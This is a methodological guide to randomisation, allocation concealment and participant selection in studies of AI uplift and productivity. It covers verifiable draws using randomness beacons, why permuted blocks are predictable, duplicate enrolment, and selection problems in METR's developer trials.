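Assigning everyone in one batch suits a study with a common start date, such as a university course or the Active Site trial, but early volunteers have to wait and some will lose interest. As a compromise, a team can assign a small batch each month. One trial that Hróbjartsson and colleagues quote planned something similar, randomising each group of participants just before that group began the intervention. A team that accepts a latecomer after the draw has to assign that person individually, so it should decide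 beforehand whether to allow latecomers.

Online studies often enrol participants on a rolling basis because they cannot wait for a full batch. Future assignments then exist while recruiters are still choosing participants, so the server has to keep them hidden for weeks or months and release each one only after that participant's consent and baseline data are final. Someone who obtains the list halfway through recruitment can influence every later enrolment.

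A weakness specific to batch randomisation is that a researcher with the whole list of participants can run the random draw, look at the groups and run it again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI model has no effect on performance and that 75 of 150 participants did well on the baseline test. These high scorers pass the final task 60% of the time and the others 20%. A researcher draws 20 times and keeps the draw that puts the most high scorers in the AI group. On average, that draw puts about 43 of them in the AI group and 32 in the control group, which gives pass rates of 43% and 37%.

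A significance test on the baseline results would miss this imbalance more than half the time. The researcher could also truthfully say that a computer had generated the groups at random. Heaton points out that a dishonest researcher could even choose a draw that balances every characteristic in the published table but is unbalanced on one that the table leaves out.

### Making a redraw visible

Most programs that produce random numbers start from a number called the seed. The same program with the same seed always produces the same results, so anyone can check a draw by repeating it. But a researcher who can choose the seed can try many and keep the one that gives the assignments they prefer.

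Heaton solves this by calculating the seed from the participants' names. He puts the names in alphabetical order, applies a hash function to them, and uses the result as the seed. A hash function turns any text or file into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and even the smallest change to the text gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can work backwards from the string to an unknown text, or find two texts that give the same string. The program then assigns each person by whether their random number is odd or even.

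As Heaton admits, a researcher can still cheat by changing the list of participants. Respelling a name, adding a participant or dropping one gives a new draw. Nothing stops the researcher from trying these changes in private before announcing that enrolment has closed.

A randomness beacon solves this problem by supplying a number that does not exist until the list is final. It is a public service that broadcasts fresh random numbers at fixed times. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs one, and NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* describes choosing the groups in a clinical trial as a possible use. In NIST's format, a beacon issues a pulse of 512 random bits at a regular interval, such as every minute. Each pulse has a timestamp and a digital signature and is linked by hashes to earlier pulses, so the operator cannot alter an old one without being detected.

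Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues (2019), in *A Reference for Randomness Beacons*, explain how to use a pulse so that others can check the draw. Before the pulse appears, the team writes a statement that specifies the following:

- which beacon and which timestamp it will use;
- the hash of the program that will make the draw;
- the hashes of any other files the program needs, such as the list of participants;
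- how it will use the program's output;
- what it will do if the beacon fails at that moment.

The team publishes the hash of this statement and the program, H. When the pulse P appears, it calculates the seed Z, where the symbol ‖ means joining two strings end to end:

Z = hash(H ‖ P)

The team fixes the list and the program before anyone knows P, so nobody can adjust them to get preferred assignments. Once P appears, only one set of assignments is consistent with the published statement. If the researcher dislikes that set and draws again, anyone who repeats the calculation will notice that the new assignments don't match the statement.

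A team could prepare many statements with different timestamps and show only the one that gave the result it liked best. For teams that do not publish their statement beforehand, Kelsey and colleagues recommend a default time of noon Universal Time, preferably on the first of the month. Any other choice needs an explanation. Publishing one dated statement in a registry is better still.

The method also requires a trustworthy beacon. In Science News' *There's no cheating this random number generator*, the researcher Roger Colbeck says the worst thing that can happen to a beacon is for someone to guess its numbers in advance. Kelsey and colleagues show how to combine several beacons so that only one of them has to be trustworthy. An uplift team hardly needs this unless it distrusts NIST's beacon.

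### The Active Site procedure

Hong and colleagues used the NIST beacon in the Active Site trial. They registered the trial on AsPredicted.org, a website for dated study plans, before participants began any activities. They also used the site to register the timestamps of the pulses that would supply the seed.

After participants had taken the LLM course, the independent statistician ran an R program that drew the assignments separately for those who preferred the morning session and those who preferred the afternoon. Participants in the two conditions worked in different rooms, and the separate draws were meant to ensure enough places in both. The statistician uploaded the assignment table directly into REDCap, which the team had set up to hide the conditions. Study staff had no access to the table. Two coordinators knew the conditions, but they only collected samples and had no part in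 the study's design, grading or analysis. A custom homepage and firewalls enforced the assignments on the study laptops.

This arrangement is better than most. The person who drew the assignment list did not recruit anyone, the recruiters never had the list, and the registered timestamps made a redraw detectable. Hong and colleagues do not mention registering a hash of the participant list. Without one, someone could in principle have reordered the names after the pulse appeared and so changed who got which condition. Doing so would have required the statistician's cooperation, or access to the participant list before the statistician used it.

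Hong and colleagues call their method "stratified simple randomisation", which suggests a separate coin toss for each person. Tossing a coin for 153 people gives a split as even as 77 to 76 only about 13% of the time. Hróbjartsson and colleagues note that stratifying has no real effect without some restriction, such as blocks. The program may therefore have fixed the group sizes. This would matter in a trial with rolling enrolment, because recruiters could learn the block sizes from a public program, but it doesn't affect concealment when everyone is assigned in a single batch.

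### When anyone can recompute the assignments

A beacon draw can be verified because the pulse and the program are public and the timestamp is in the registration. The same information lets anyone who has the list of participants, in the order the program reads it, reproduce the statistician's assignments, even if REDCap is set to hide the table.

With rolling enrolment, a public seed would destroy concealment, because a recruiter could calculate the whole future sequence on the day the seed was published and consult it before approaching each applicant. Hróbjartsson and colleagues say that a protocol can describe simple randomisation openly because it is perfectly unpredictable. That is true of the method, but a particular sequence becomes predictable once its seed is public.

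In the Active Site trial, a determined staff member could probably have worked out the assignments, unless the program used an order or an input that only the statistician knew. The program is on a public website, the investigators had registered the timestamps themselves, and Hong and colleagues do not describe any secret value in the seed. They do not say whether staff had the participant list in the right order, but staff ran recruitment and scheduling, so they must have had the names and preferred sessions in some form.

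Recomputing the list could not have affected enrolment, which had closed, but it could have unblinded graders and analysts. A grader would also have needed to connect a sample to a person, and samples carried random codes that participants were told to keep secret. If the program had used a list of those codes, the grader could have skipped that step. Staff could more easily have learned a participant's condition by seeing which room they worked in. The weakness was probably harmless here, since nothing in the published account suggests that anyone recomputed the list and most of the outcomes were instrument readings. Other teams should avoid it in studies with rolling enrolment or essays to grade.

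### Adding a secret to the seed

The team can keep the draw verifiable and stop staff from recomputing it by mixing in a value that only the statistician knows. Before the pulse appears, the statistician generates a long random string, s, and calculates its hash:

C = hash(s)

The team includes C in its published statement. This is a hash commitment: the statistician has fixed s without revealing it. When the pulse appears, the seed becomes:

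Z = hash(H ‖ P ‖ s)

Staff may know H, P, the program and the list, but they cannot calculate Z without s. The statistician cannot choose s to produce a preferred draw, because P did not exist when C was published and no other string will match C. After the analysis, the statistician reveals s. Anyone can then check that its hash is C, recalculate the seed and repeat the draw. Similarly, each pulse in the NIST format includes the hash of a random value that the beacon reveals in the next pulse.

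The secret s has to be long. If it were a six-digit number, a staff member could hash all million possibilities in about a second and see which one matched C. A computer-generated string of 256 random bits has too many possible values to search this way.

R's `set.seed` function accepts only a 32-bit integer, which allows about four billion seeds. If a program shortens Z to fit, someone who has learned the conditions of a few dozen participants could try every seed, find the one that matches those conditions and read off everyone else's. The program can avoid this by calculating hash(Z ‖ ID) for each participant's study ID and putting the half with the lowest results in the AI condition. This also makes the order of the list irrelevant.

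A statistician who dislikes the result could still claim to have lost the secret value s and ask for another draw. If a second independent person holds a sealed copy, losing s is no longer a reason to redraw. Keeping s secret does not protect the finished table, which still needs to be in a locked file that only a few named people can open.

With rolling enrolment, a team can instead use a new pulse for each person. The server locks the participant's record, and the next pulse then decides the condition. Later assignments do not exist yet, so nobody can steal them. In its simplest form, this method is a coin toss for each participant, so the groups may end up unequal. The server must also keep every locked record, or a recruiter could delete an unwelcome assignment and enter the same person again.

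### A minimum procedure for a small team

These steps are for a batch. They need one person from outside the team, such as a colleague from another department, and perhaps a day of work.

1. Write the program that will make the draw and test it on invented participants.
2. Collect consent and baseline results from everyone, give each person a random study ID, and close the list.
3. Ask the outsider to generate the secret, leave a sealed copy with a second person outside the team, and send the team only its hash.
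4. Publish a dated statement with the hashes of the program, the list and the secret, the timestamp of a future pulse, and rules for a missing pulse and for latecomers.
5. After the pulse, have the outsider run the program once and load the assignments into the server or trial software. Recruiters and graders should have no administrator rights there.
6. Let the server switch on the right tool when each participant starts the first session, and log any manual change.
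7. After the analysis, publish the secret, the program and the assignments by study ID. State who drew the sequence, how the team concealed it and whether anyone who enrolled or assigned participants had access to it, as the checklist from Hopewell and colleagues requires.

With rolling enrolment, the team publishes its statement before recruitment opens, and the outsider draws a sequence of numbered places instead of assigning named people. The server gives out the next place only after a participant's consent and baseline results are locked. The secret is essential in this case, and if the sequence uses blocks, the program that reveals their sizes must also stay private until enrolment ends.

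A team that wants a simpler procedure can leave out the beacon and the secret. If an outsider draws the list once and loads it into software that recruiters cannot open, the assignments are concealed, though readers have to trust that there was only one draw. The outsider should still save the program and the seed. Coppock warns in *Design and Analysis of Experiments with randomizr* that researchers have often lost track of how they assigned people by the time they write up an experiment. His free R package makes the assignment easy to reproduce.

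## Stopping the interface and the schedule from revealing an assignment early

A team can store its allocation sequence on a secure server and still reveal assignments before enrolment is final. Volunteers may find a clue to their condition in a link, an invitation or a timetable, though careful preparation removes nearly all of these clues. Recruiters may also work out the next assignment from the ones they have already seen. How well they can guess depends mainly on the type of random sequence. Permuted blocks, the most common restricted type, are among the easiest to guess.

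### Links, accounts and dashboards

Online studies often send participants to their tool through a link. If the link ends in "group=ai" or "group=control", whoever pastes it into an email knows the assignment before the volunteer has consented. Volunteers can read it too, and some will try to switch groups by editing it. Neutral codes such as A and B help only until someone finds out which is which. A safer link contains only a random study ID, and the server looks up the condition after it has locked the consent form and baseline results. Some web pages load both tools and hide one, so a curious participant can find the setting in the page's code. The server should hold back everything that differs between the conditions until enrolment is final.

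If a team creates the AI group's chatbot accounts a week early, the chatbot company may email that group a welcome message, and control participants who hear about it can work out why they did not get one. The team can instead create accounts for everyone and activate half of them later, or use accounts that belong to the study. In the Active Site trial, participants used their assigned tools only on study laptops and phones during study hours, so the team did not need to send them anything in advance. Consent forms can also reveal the assignment if only the AI group's form explains how the company stores conversations. Everyone should sign the same form, which should describe both conditions.

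Staff can also learn assignments from software that never displays them. If a recruitment dashboard shows a running total for each condition, a recruiter can work out a new participant's assignment by checking which total went up. A bill for chatbot use or a list of active accounts may also reveal assignments. Recruiters should see only the total number of people enrolled, and someone who does not recruit can monitor the separate totals.

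### Training and timetables

If a team invites only the AI group to practise with the tool before the study begins, the invitation reveals everyone's condition. Volunteers who hoped for the chatbot but were not invited can then leave before the baseline test or put little effort into it.

The LLM course in the Active Site trial did not reveal assignments early because everyone took it before random assignment. Hong and colleagues wanted all participants to start with similar familiarity with LLMs. Participants worked at their own pace through exercises on writing prompts, getting a model to read images and documents, and dealing with false answers. The exercises did not favour any company's model or use examples from the study's tasks.

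Training everyone has drawbacks. The 76 control participants spent about 300 hours in total learning a skill they could not use in the study, and the course may have made some of them keener to use a chatbot at home. The comparison also shows only what access to LLMs does for people who have had some training, not the combined effect of access and training. A novice without the course might gain less from a chatbot. A team that wants to measure the combined effect can train the LLM group in the first working session, once nobody can change who is in the study, and give the control group an equally long lesson on searching the web.

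A schedule can reveal assignments early when a team has only one room and gives the AI group the mornings and the control group the afternoons. A recruiter who asks whether an applicant is free in the mornings is then asking whether they can be in the AI group. Applicants with afternoon jobs can only join the AI group, so the groups will differ in who has a job, even if the allocation list was random. In the Active Site trial, the separate draws for mornings and afternoons put both conditions in each session, so nobody could infer an assignment from the time of day. A team that uses separate rooms, as that trial did, should leave the room number off the calendar invitation and direct people to their rooms when they arrive for the first session. If the conditions have to run at different times, the team should accept only people who can attend at either time and announce the times after the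 draw.

People in online studies have many chances to act on an early clue about their assignment. *Participant Recruitment and Engagement in Automated eHealth Trial Registration* cites a review of web-based treatments for psychological disorders in which seven studies reported losing between 4% and 52% of people before treatment began. The same article argues that web-based recruitment still gets too little attention, even though CONSORT-EHEALTH adapts the CONSORT reporting checklist for trials of websites and apps. The article recommends counting the people who are potential participants, are eligible, consent, and complete the baseline measures. An uplift team can use these counts to look for leaks. If many people leave straight after one screen, the team should check whether that screen hints at the condition.

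### Reloading the page and signing up again

If a program draws a new random number whenever a page loads, participants can reload it until they get the condition they want. Suppose 200 people enrol and 40 of them are keen enough to keep reloading until the chatbot appears. If the other 160 split evenly, the AI group has 120 people, including all 40 enthusiasts, and the control group has 80 people and no enthusiasts. The server can prevent this by saving the first assignment under the participant's ID and returning the same one on every later visit.

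It is harder to stop people from signing up again under another name. *Methodological Challenges in Online Trials* says they may do this to reach the other condition or to collect a second payment. It cites a web survey in which 11% of responses were repeats and one person had submitted 65. According to *Methodological Challenges in Web-Based Trials*, participants who re-register after an unwanted assignment are the biggest risk to randomisation in this kind of trial.

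In that second article, the researchers were testing an online toolkit for relatives and took several precautions. Each registration required a working email address and a phone number that nobody had registered with before. Software compared phone numbers, postcodes and addresses with those of earlier participants. The researchers also made the control condition more attractive by explaining its advantages and promising the control group the toolkit's contents after the trial. They paid participants only after they had completed the baseline questionnaire.

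Uplift researchers can copy most of this. Participants are probably less tempted to re-register if the study offers a chatbot that anyone can use at home than if it offers an expensive or unreleased model. But in a study of dangerous capabilities, the team may be unable to promise the control group access to the model afterwards. The Active Site trial, for example, ran its models without their safety classifiers, and it would be irresponsible to offer participants access to such models as a reward.

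The timing of the check for duplicate accounts also matters. Under the protocol for *Evaluation of an online Diabetes Needs Assessment Tool (DNAT) for health professionals*, the team blocks repeated email addresses at enrolment and looks for matching names shortly after randomisation. If someone has two accounts, the team keeps the first one with a completed baseline test and disables the other. Keeping the first account is right, because keeping the one in current use would let people choose their condition, but they may already have seen both conditions by the time of the check. *Methods for Authenticating Participants in Fully Web-Based Mobile App Trials* describes how the team running iReach, a trial of an HIV-prevention app for teenagers, tried to remove duplicates before randomisation by looking for inconsistent answers and examining how long people took over the baseline questionnaire.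 An uplift team that assigns everyone in one batch can easily do this between closing enrolment and randomising.

Strict identity checks are not always appropriate. *Data Integrity Issues With Web-Based Studies* describes two trials of a website with stories of recovery from mental illness. The team let people register with just an email address, because formal checks might have contributed to paranoia among participants who had experienced psychosis.

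Teams also need to trace duplicates that get through. *The detection and management of attempted fraud during an online randomised trial* describes a trial in which 268 of the 603 randomisations during one period were duplicates. Many studies keep names apart from results to protect privacy, but this trial had no link at all between the two, so the team could not tell which results to remove. It excluded all 603 from the main analysis, leaving 638 others. If an independent person had held a file linking names to study IDs, the team could probably have kept many of the genuine participants in the analysis.

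### Guessing the next assignment

In an unblinded study, staff soon learn which condition each participant got, and they can use past assignments to guess the next one. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Risk of selection bias in randomised trials*, cite a survey in which 16% of investigators admitted keeping track of past assignments to try to predict the next. They treat this kind of prediction as a problem that can remain after adequate allocation concealment. Berger (2016), in *Risk of selection bias in randomized trials*, objects that assignments aren't fully concealed if people can predict them. Berger's usage is more helpful because a recruiter who guesses correctly can do the same harm as one who has read the list.

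Permuted blocks are easy to guess because they have to end with equal numbers. Take blocks of four, each with two AI places and two control places:

- The recruiter can only toss a coin for the first place, so the chance of a correct guess is 1/2.
- Suppose it was an AI place. Two of the three remaining places are control places, so the recruiter guesses control and is right with a chance of 2/3.
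- One time in three, the second place was also an AI place, and the third is then certain to be a control place. Two times in three, the block has had one of each and the recruiter tosses a coin again. The chance of a correct guess is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.
- Only one place is left at the end, so the chance is 1.

The expected number of correct guesses in a block is therefore:

1/2 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 1 = 2.83 out of 4, or 71%

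The recruiter here guesses whichever condition has come up less often and tosses a coin when the two are level. With simple randomisation, which is a separate coin toss for each participant, the recruiter would guess 2 out of 4 assignments correctly on average. Uschner, Hilgers and Heussen (2018), in *The impact of selection bias in randomized multi-arm parallel group clinical trials*, trace this guessing method to a 1957 paper by the statisticians David Blackwell and J. L. Hodges, who first used it to measure selection bias formally.

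### From correct guesses to a false result

Suppose the AI model has no effect, but the recruiter prefers it and has several applicants to choose from. When expecting an AI assignment, the recruiter enters someone who would score d above average, and when expecting a control assignment, someone who would score d below. Let g be the share of the recruiter's guesses that are correct.

A share g of the AI group entered when the recruiter correctly expected an AI place, and scores d above average. The rest, 1 − g, entered because of a wrong guess and score d below average. The AI group's average is therefore:

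gd − (1 − g)d = d(2g − 1)

The control group is below average by the same amount, so the false difference between the groups is:

2d(2g − 1)

With d = 0.2 standard deviations and g = 0.71, the model appears to raise scores by about 0.17 standard deviations. Under the conversion Page and colleagues use, a true pass rate of 40% in both groups would appear to be 47% with AI. A recruiter who could read the whole list would have g = 1 and cause a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, so blocks of four allow about two fifths of the bias that an open list would.

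A d of 0.2 is realistic. Picking the better of two random applicants with perfect judgement yields someone who is, on average, 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. A recruiter whose impressions correlate at only 0.35 with applicants' later scores would achieve 0.2. The calculation is still close to a worst case, because it assumes that the recruiter tracks every assignment and always has a second applicant available. Probably neither is true of most recruiters, and some will favour the control group.

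Exploiting a predictable sequence also requires knowledge of past assignments and some freedom over which participant or task comes next. In a fully automated online study, participants know only their own condition and nobody picks them, so a predictable sequence does little damage. The danger is much greater when investigators randomise tasks and let participants choose the next one, because each participant knows all of their own past assignments. In a block of two AI tasks and two control tasks, a programmer who has been assigned AI, AI and control knows that the next task will be without AI. The team should have the programmer fix the whole list of tasks before the first draw, or use simple randomisation.

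Adding more conditions does not solve the problem. Uschner and colleagues examined trials with several groups where an investigator favours some treatments and guesses the next assignment from the current group sizes. The share of random sequences that raised the false-positive rate stayed the same as the number of groups grew, and was higher with smaller blocks. A study that compares no AI, unrestricted AI and guided AI therefore needs the same precautions as one with two conditions.

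### Small blocks in real trials

Berger, Bour and colleagues (2021), in *A roadmap to using randomization in clinical trials*, describe a trial of the drug etanercept in 51 children and teenagers with arthritis. The investigators used blocks of two, with separate lists at each hospital for patients with few and with many inflamed joints. They reversed the order of corresponding blocks, so if a block in one list began with the placebo, its counterpart in the other began with the drug. Anyone who learned one patient's treatment could therefore work out the other three assignments in the two blocks. The trial was double-blind at this stage, which made this less likely, but reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration still identified the design as vulnerable to selection bias. Symptoms returned in 28% of patients on the drug and 81% on the placebo. The blocks of two could have contributed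 to this large gap, but the design doesn't show that anyone exploited them. An uplift team could easily make the same mistake by reversing the morning list to produce the afternoon one.

Some assignments can be known in advance in larger blocks too. *Physical exercise augmented cognitive behaviour therapy for older adults*, a trial protocol, discusses this problem. The trial used blocks of ten, so anyone who tracked the first nine assignments would know the tenth. There was also a 44% chance that someone who tracked the first eight would know both of the last two. The investigators accepted the risk because the hospital needed to plan its staffing, and they said that nobody tracked the assignments. The calculation used for blocks of four shows that a recruiter who did track them would guess 65% correctly on average.

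Indirect evidence suggests that people exploit small blocks. Hopewell and colleagues cite a study of 179 unblinded trials in which small blocks were associated with subversion of the randomisation.

### Choosing a sequence that is hard to guess

Varying the block size at random and keeping the sizes secret, a common remedy that *Blocked Randomization with Randomly Selected Block Sizes* recommends, does little to reduce correct guesses. The groups are equal in size at the end of every block, so the recruiter can keep a running count for the whole study and guess whichever condition is behind. With equal numbers of blocks of two, four and six, guessing this way is right 8.43 times in every 12, or 70%, almost the same as with fixed blocks of four. Keeping the sizes secret only prevents the recruiter from knowing which guesses are certain. Larger blocks reduce correct guesses more, but the recruiter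 can still guess 62% of assignments correctly with blocks of 20. Kahan and colleagues conclude that neither measure reduces the risk to an acceptable level when each site has its own blocks.

The big stick procedure is harder to predict. The server tosses a fair coin for each participant until one group leads by a set limit, such as three people. It then assigns the next participant to the smaller group and resumes tossing. With a limit of three, it forces about one assignment in six, and the recruiter can guess the others no better than chance. The maximal procedure has the same aim and chooses at random from all the sequences that stay within the limit. The big stick is easier to run one participant at a time because each assignment depends only on the current difference in group sizes.

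Berger and colleagues simulated 12 types of sequence for a trial with 50 participants. The shares of correct guesses in the table come from their measure of predictability, and the false differences come from the formula above with d = 0.2. The values for blocks of four are slightly lower than those given earlier because 50 is not a multiple of four.

| Sequence for 50 participants | Correct guesses | False difference (standard deviations) | Largest possible lead of one group |
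|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks of two | 75% | 0.20 | 1 |
| Blocks of four | 70% | 0.16 | 2 |
| Big stick with a limit of three | 58% | 0.06 | 3 |
| One block of 50 | 58% | 0.06 | 25 halfway, none at the end |
| Simple randomisation | 50% | 0 | No limit |

Berger and colleagues also simulated trials in which the treatment has no effect but a recruiter shifts scores by half a standard deviation. The false positive rate of a standard significance test should be 5%. It was about 38 to 40% with blocks of two, about 7.5% with the big stick design and 5% with simple randomisation.

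### What unequal groups cost

Simple randomisation makes assignments impossible to predict but can leave the groups unequal. Among 50 participants, a split of 20 to 30 or worse happens about one time in five. This reduces precision less than most people expect. If the groups differ by D people out of n, the study is about as precise as a balanced one with D²/n fewer participants. A split of 20 to 30 is therefore like losing 10²/50 = 2 participants, and the average loss is one participant, whatever the size of the study. For this reason, Kahan and colleagues think investigators should use simple randomisation more often. Only four of the 152 unblinded trials in their review of major medical journals from 2010 reported using it.

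Hopewell and colleagues are more cautious and suggest that some restriction may be useful with fewer than about 200 participants. Most of the uplift studies in Paskov and colleagues' interviews were probably smaller than that, since the median was 110. Small groups can also differ by chance in education or skill, though investigators can adjust for this in the analysis if they measured both at baseline. Practical limits may matter more, for example when a laboratory has 25 chatbot workstations and so cannot take 30 people in the AI group.

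Berger rejects simple randomisation for a different reason. It will eventually produce a split such as 95 to 5, and he thinks any researcher who saw this would draw again. Researchers who say they use simple randomisation would therefore be following an unwritten rule about which splits they accept. He would rather they wrote the rule down as a limit, as the big stick requires. This is a good reason to set the rule in advance, but a weak reason to reject simple randomisation, because such extreme splits are very rare in studies of 100 people.

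His other objection is that one group may enrol mostly early and the other mostly late. This could easily matter in an uplift study with rolling enrolment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists mid-study model updates as a threat to a sound comparison, and the Active Site participants received GPT-5 on day 28 of their eight weeks. Volunteers may also change, for example if enthusiasts sign up first. But when Berger and colleagues simulated a steady drift over time, simple randomisation kept the false-positive rate at 5%. Drift made real effects harder to detect but didn't favour either group on average.

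Berger and colleagues ranked the big stick with a limit of three first and simple randomisation last. The ranking depends on how they combined balance and predictability into one score, which treats losing the equivalent of one participant as about equally bad as making every second assignment certain. That is too harsh on simple randomisation when recruiters are unblinded and can choose among applicants, because such a recruiter can do far more damage than the loss of one participant.

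Batch randomisation lets the team make the groups exactly equal without making any assignment predictable. But if someone withdraws after the draw and the team gives their place to a person on the waiting list, whoever chooses that person may already know which condition they will be assigned to. The team should either leave the place empty or make a new draw for the replacement.

With rolling enrolment, simple randomisation works well for studies of 200 people or more. The big stick suits smaller studies, and a limit of four or five would make assignments harder to guess than the limit of three in the table. A study at several sites should apply the limit to the total across all sites, because recruiters seldom know the assignments at other sites. Teams can also separate recruitment from the rest of the study. Recruiters who never attend sessions, never see a dashboard with separate totals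 for each arm and never hear which participants have the chatbot cannot predict the next assignment, whatever the sequence. Only two of the 152 trials that Kahan and colleagues reviewed reported blinding their recruiters, although an uplift study that recruits by email could easily do so.

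## When participants avoid or get round the no-AI condition

Allocation concealment prevents anyone from choosing a participant or task to suit the next assignment, but volunteers still learn from the consent form that they may have to work without AI. Those who rely on AI may decline to take part, keep some of their work out of the study, leave work unfinished or secretly use a chatbot. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran two studies of programmers in which this problem was minor in the first and the main obstacle in the second.

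### METR's early-2025 study

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as bugs to fix, and split up any that would take more than two hours. They then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, a simulated coin toss determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

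Because the task list was made before conditions were assigned, a developer could not save an easy task for the no-AI condition. The list also fixed what counted as a task. A study that instead counts lines of code or finished pieces of work can show a gain from AI when AI only makes code longer or leads people to split their work into smaller pieces.

The assignment cannot have influenced the forecasts, so Becker and colleagues could use them to adjust for difficulty. They fitted this equation:

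log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F

T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast of how long it would take without AI, and AI is 1 if the developer could use AI tools and 0 otherwise. The proportional change in time due to AI is exp(β) − 1.

After adjustment for task difficulty, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The unadjusted figure was 34%, because the tasks in the AI condition happened to be slightly harder. Developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20%.

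This procedure could not stop a developer from leaving a task off the list or declining to take part. Becker and colleagues suggested that heavy AI users might have stayed away, though no developer had said so during recruitment. After the study, one participant said they would probably not join another because they did not want to do half their work without AI. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, another participant found it plausible that AI had slowed developers down on "a selected kind of tasks", but expected people to misinterpret the result.

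### METR's late-2025 study

METR began a larger study in August 2025, as developers were adopting agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can write and test code with little supervision. Developers again described each task before it was randomly assigned. METR (2026) published the results in February 2026 but warned that they were an unreliable guide to AI's current effect. In the table, a negative change means that tasks took less time with AI, and brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

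| | Early-2025 study | Late-2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 57, including 10 from the early-2025 study |
| Tasks | 246 | More than 800 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% (+2% to +39%) | Returning developers: −18% (−38% to +9%). New developers: −4% (−15% to +9%) |

Neither late-2025 estimate rules out a slowdown, but METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, mainly because of what developers said in conversation. More developers were refusing to take part. In a METR survey, 30% to 50% of participants said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks.

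METR attributes this mainly to developers' rising expectations of AI, although it thinks the pay cut probably contributed. Because better tools and lower pay came at the same time, METR cannot separate their effects. It also cannot tell how much the tools improved, because the 10 developers who returned may differ from the six who did not, and they may have entered different kinds of tasks.

### Joining, entering tasks and finishing them

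When a developer declines to join a study or holds back a task, the study covers a narrower set of developers or tasks, but its comparison of work with and without AI remains fair. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 100 tasks of equal length. AI would save 10% of the time on half of them and 60% on the other half, or 35% overall. The developer holds back 30 of the tasks that AI would speed up most. AI would save about 24% of the time on the remaining 70. Assigning each of those tasks to AI or no AI by coin toss gives an unbiased estimate of that 24%, which is too low an estimate for all 100 tasks.

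A developer who holds back a task does not know which condition it would get, so the task is equally unavailable to both. The harm therefore differs from that done by a recruiter who guesses the next assignment.

Failing to finish a task is worse because the developer already knows the condition. Suppose AI has no effect on how long tasks take, and each condition has ten one-hour tasks and ten three-hour tasks. The average is two hours in both. If developers give up on five of the long no-AI tasks, the finished no-AI tasks average one hour and 40 minutes, so AI appears to make tasks take 20% longer. The estimate isn't correct even for a narrower population, because the finished tasks in the two conditions are no longer the same mix.

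An error of this kind could in principle have produced the early-2025 result, but the unfinished tasks were split almost evenly between the two conditions. Developers had promised to complete every task they entered, and they left seven no-AI tasks and six AI tasks unfinished. Among developers who finished all their tasks, the slowdown was 21%.

The developers also deliberately dropped 24 tasks, including 11 that proved too hard. Becker and colleagues reviewed these tasks, questioned the developers and concluded that the condition had not influenced the decisions. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since a task may be too hard only for someone without AI. If all 24 had been no-AI tasks, the coin tosses would have split the tasks 142 to 141 before developers left any unfinished. Chance alone would produce a split as uneven as the final 136 to 110 about one time in ten, so the imbalance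 is weak evidence of a problem, but it is a good reason for future studies to publish the condition of every dropped task.

The developer in the late-2025 study who did not finish any no-AI tasks has completion times only for AI tasks, so pooling everyone's tasks could make that developer's usual speed look like an effect of AI. Comparing each developer only with themselves avoids this problem, but then that developer contributes nothing to the estimate.

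### How far METR's estimate may be off

METR considers its late-2025 estimate a likely lower bound on how much AI sped these developers up. This depends on whether AI would have helped most with the tasks developers held back. Developers' expectations are poor evidence of the size of the gain, because their forecasts in the early-2025 study were wrong by more than 40 percentage points. But the developers in that study could tell which tasks suited AI better, since AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings (about a third or more).

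*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a similar pattern in the late-2025 data. AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the others. TFD tried different cut-offs and wanted one that leaned towards large effects, so the real difference may be smaller.

TFD then roughly estimates what the study might have missed. It assumes that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that the missing developers resembled the one AI had apparently helped most, by 25%. Under these assumptions, the overall saving rises from 6% to about 20%. TFD stresses that this estimate cannot truly correct for selection.

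The assumption that half the tasks are missing is probably an overestimate. In METR's survey, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks, and METR believes that selection affected only a minority of tasks. However, the missing tasks may be unlike any in the data. Cutting 20 hours to two saves 90% of the time, far more than the most favourable estimate for any developer in the study. The late-2025 study is therefore decent evidence that AI was not greatly slowing these developers down on the tasks they entered, but it is a poor guide to how much AI helped the heaviest users.

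The estimate is also not strictly a lower bound, because two problems could push it either way. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, had trouble reporting how long a task took. Some developers also produced work of different quality with AI.

### METR's work since then

METR said in February that it was considering shorter and more intensive trials, higher pay, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer, rather than each task, to a condition. No redesigned developer trial appears in METR's *Featured Research* or in its *Notes*, which lists informal research updates up to 16 November 2026. METR has instead published studies that don't require a no-AI condition.

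METR (2026) used transcripts of seven staff members' work with Claude Code to estimate how much longer the same tasks would have taken without it. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times as long. The researcher regards them as a soft upper bound on the real gain, partly because people give an agent different tasks from the ones they would do themselves.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. But only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the survey may also have selection bias. METR notes that participants in its early-2025 study had greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

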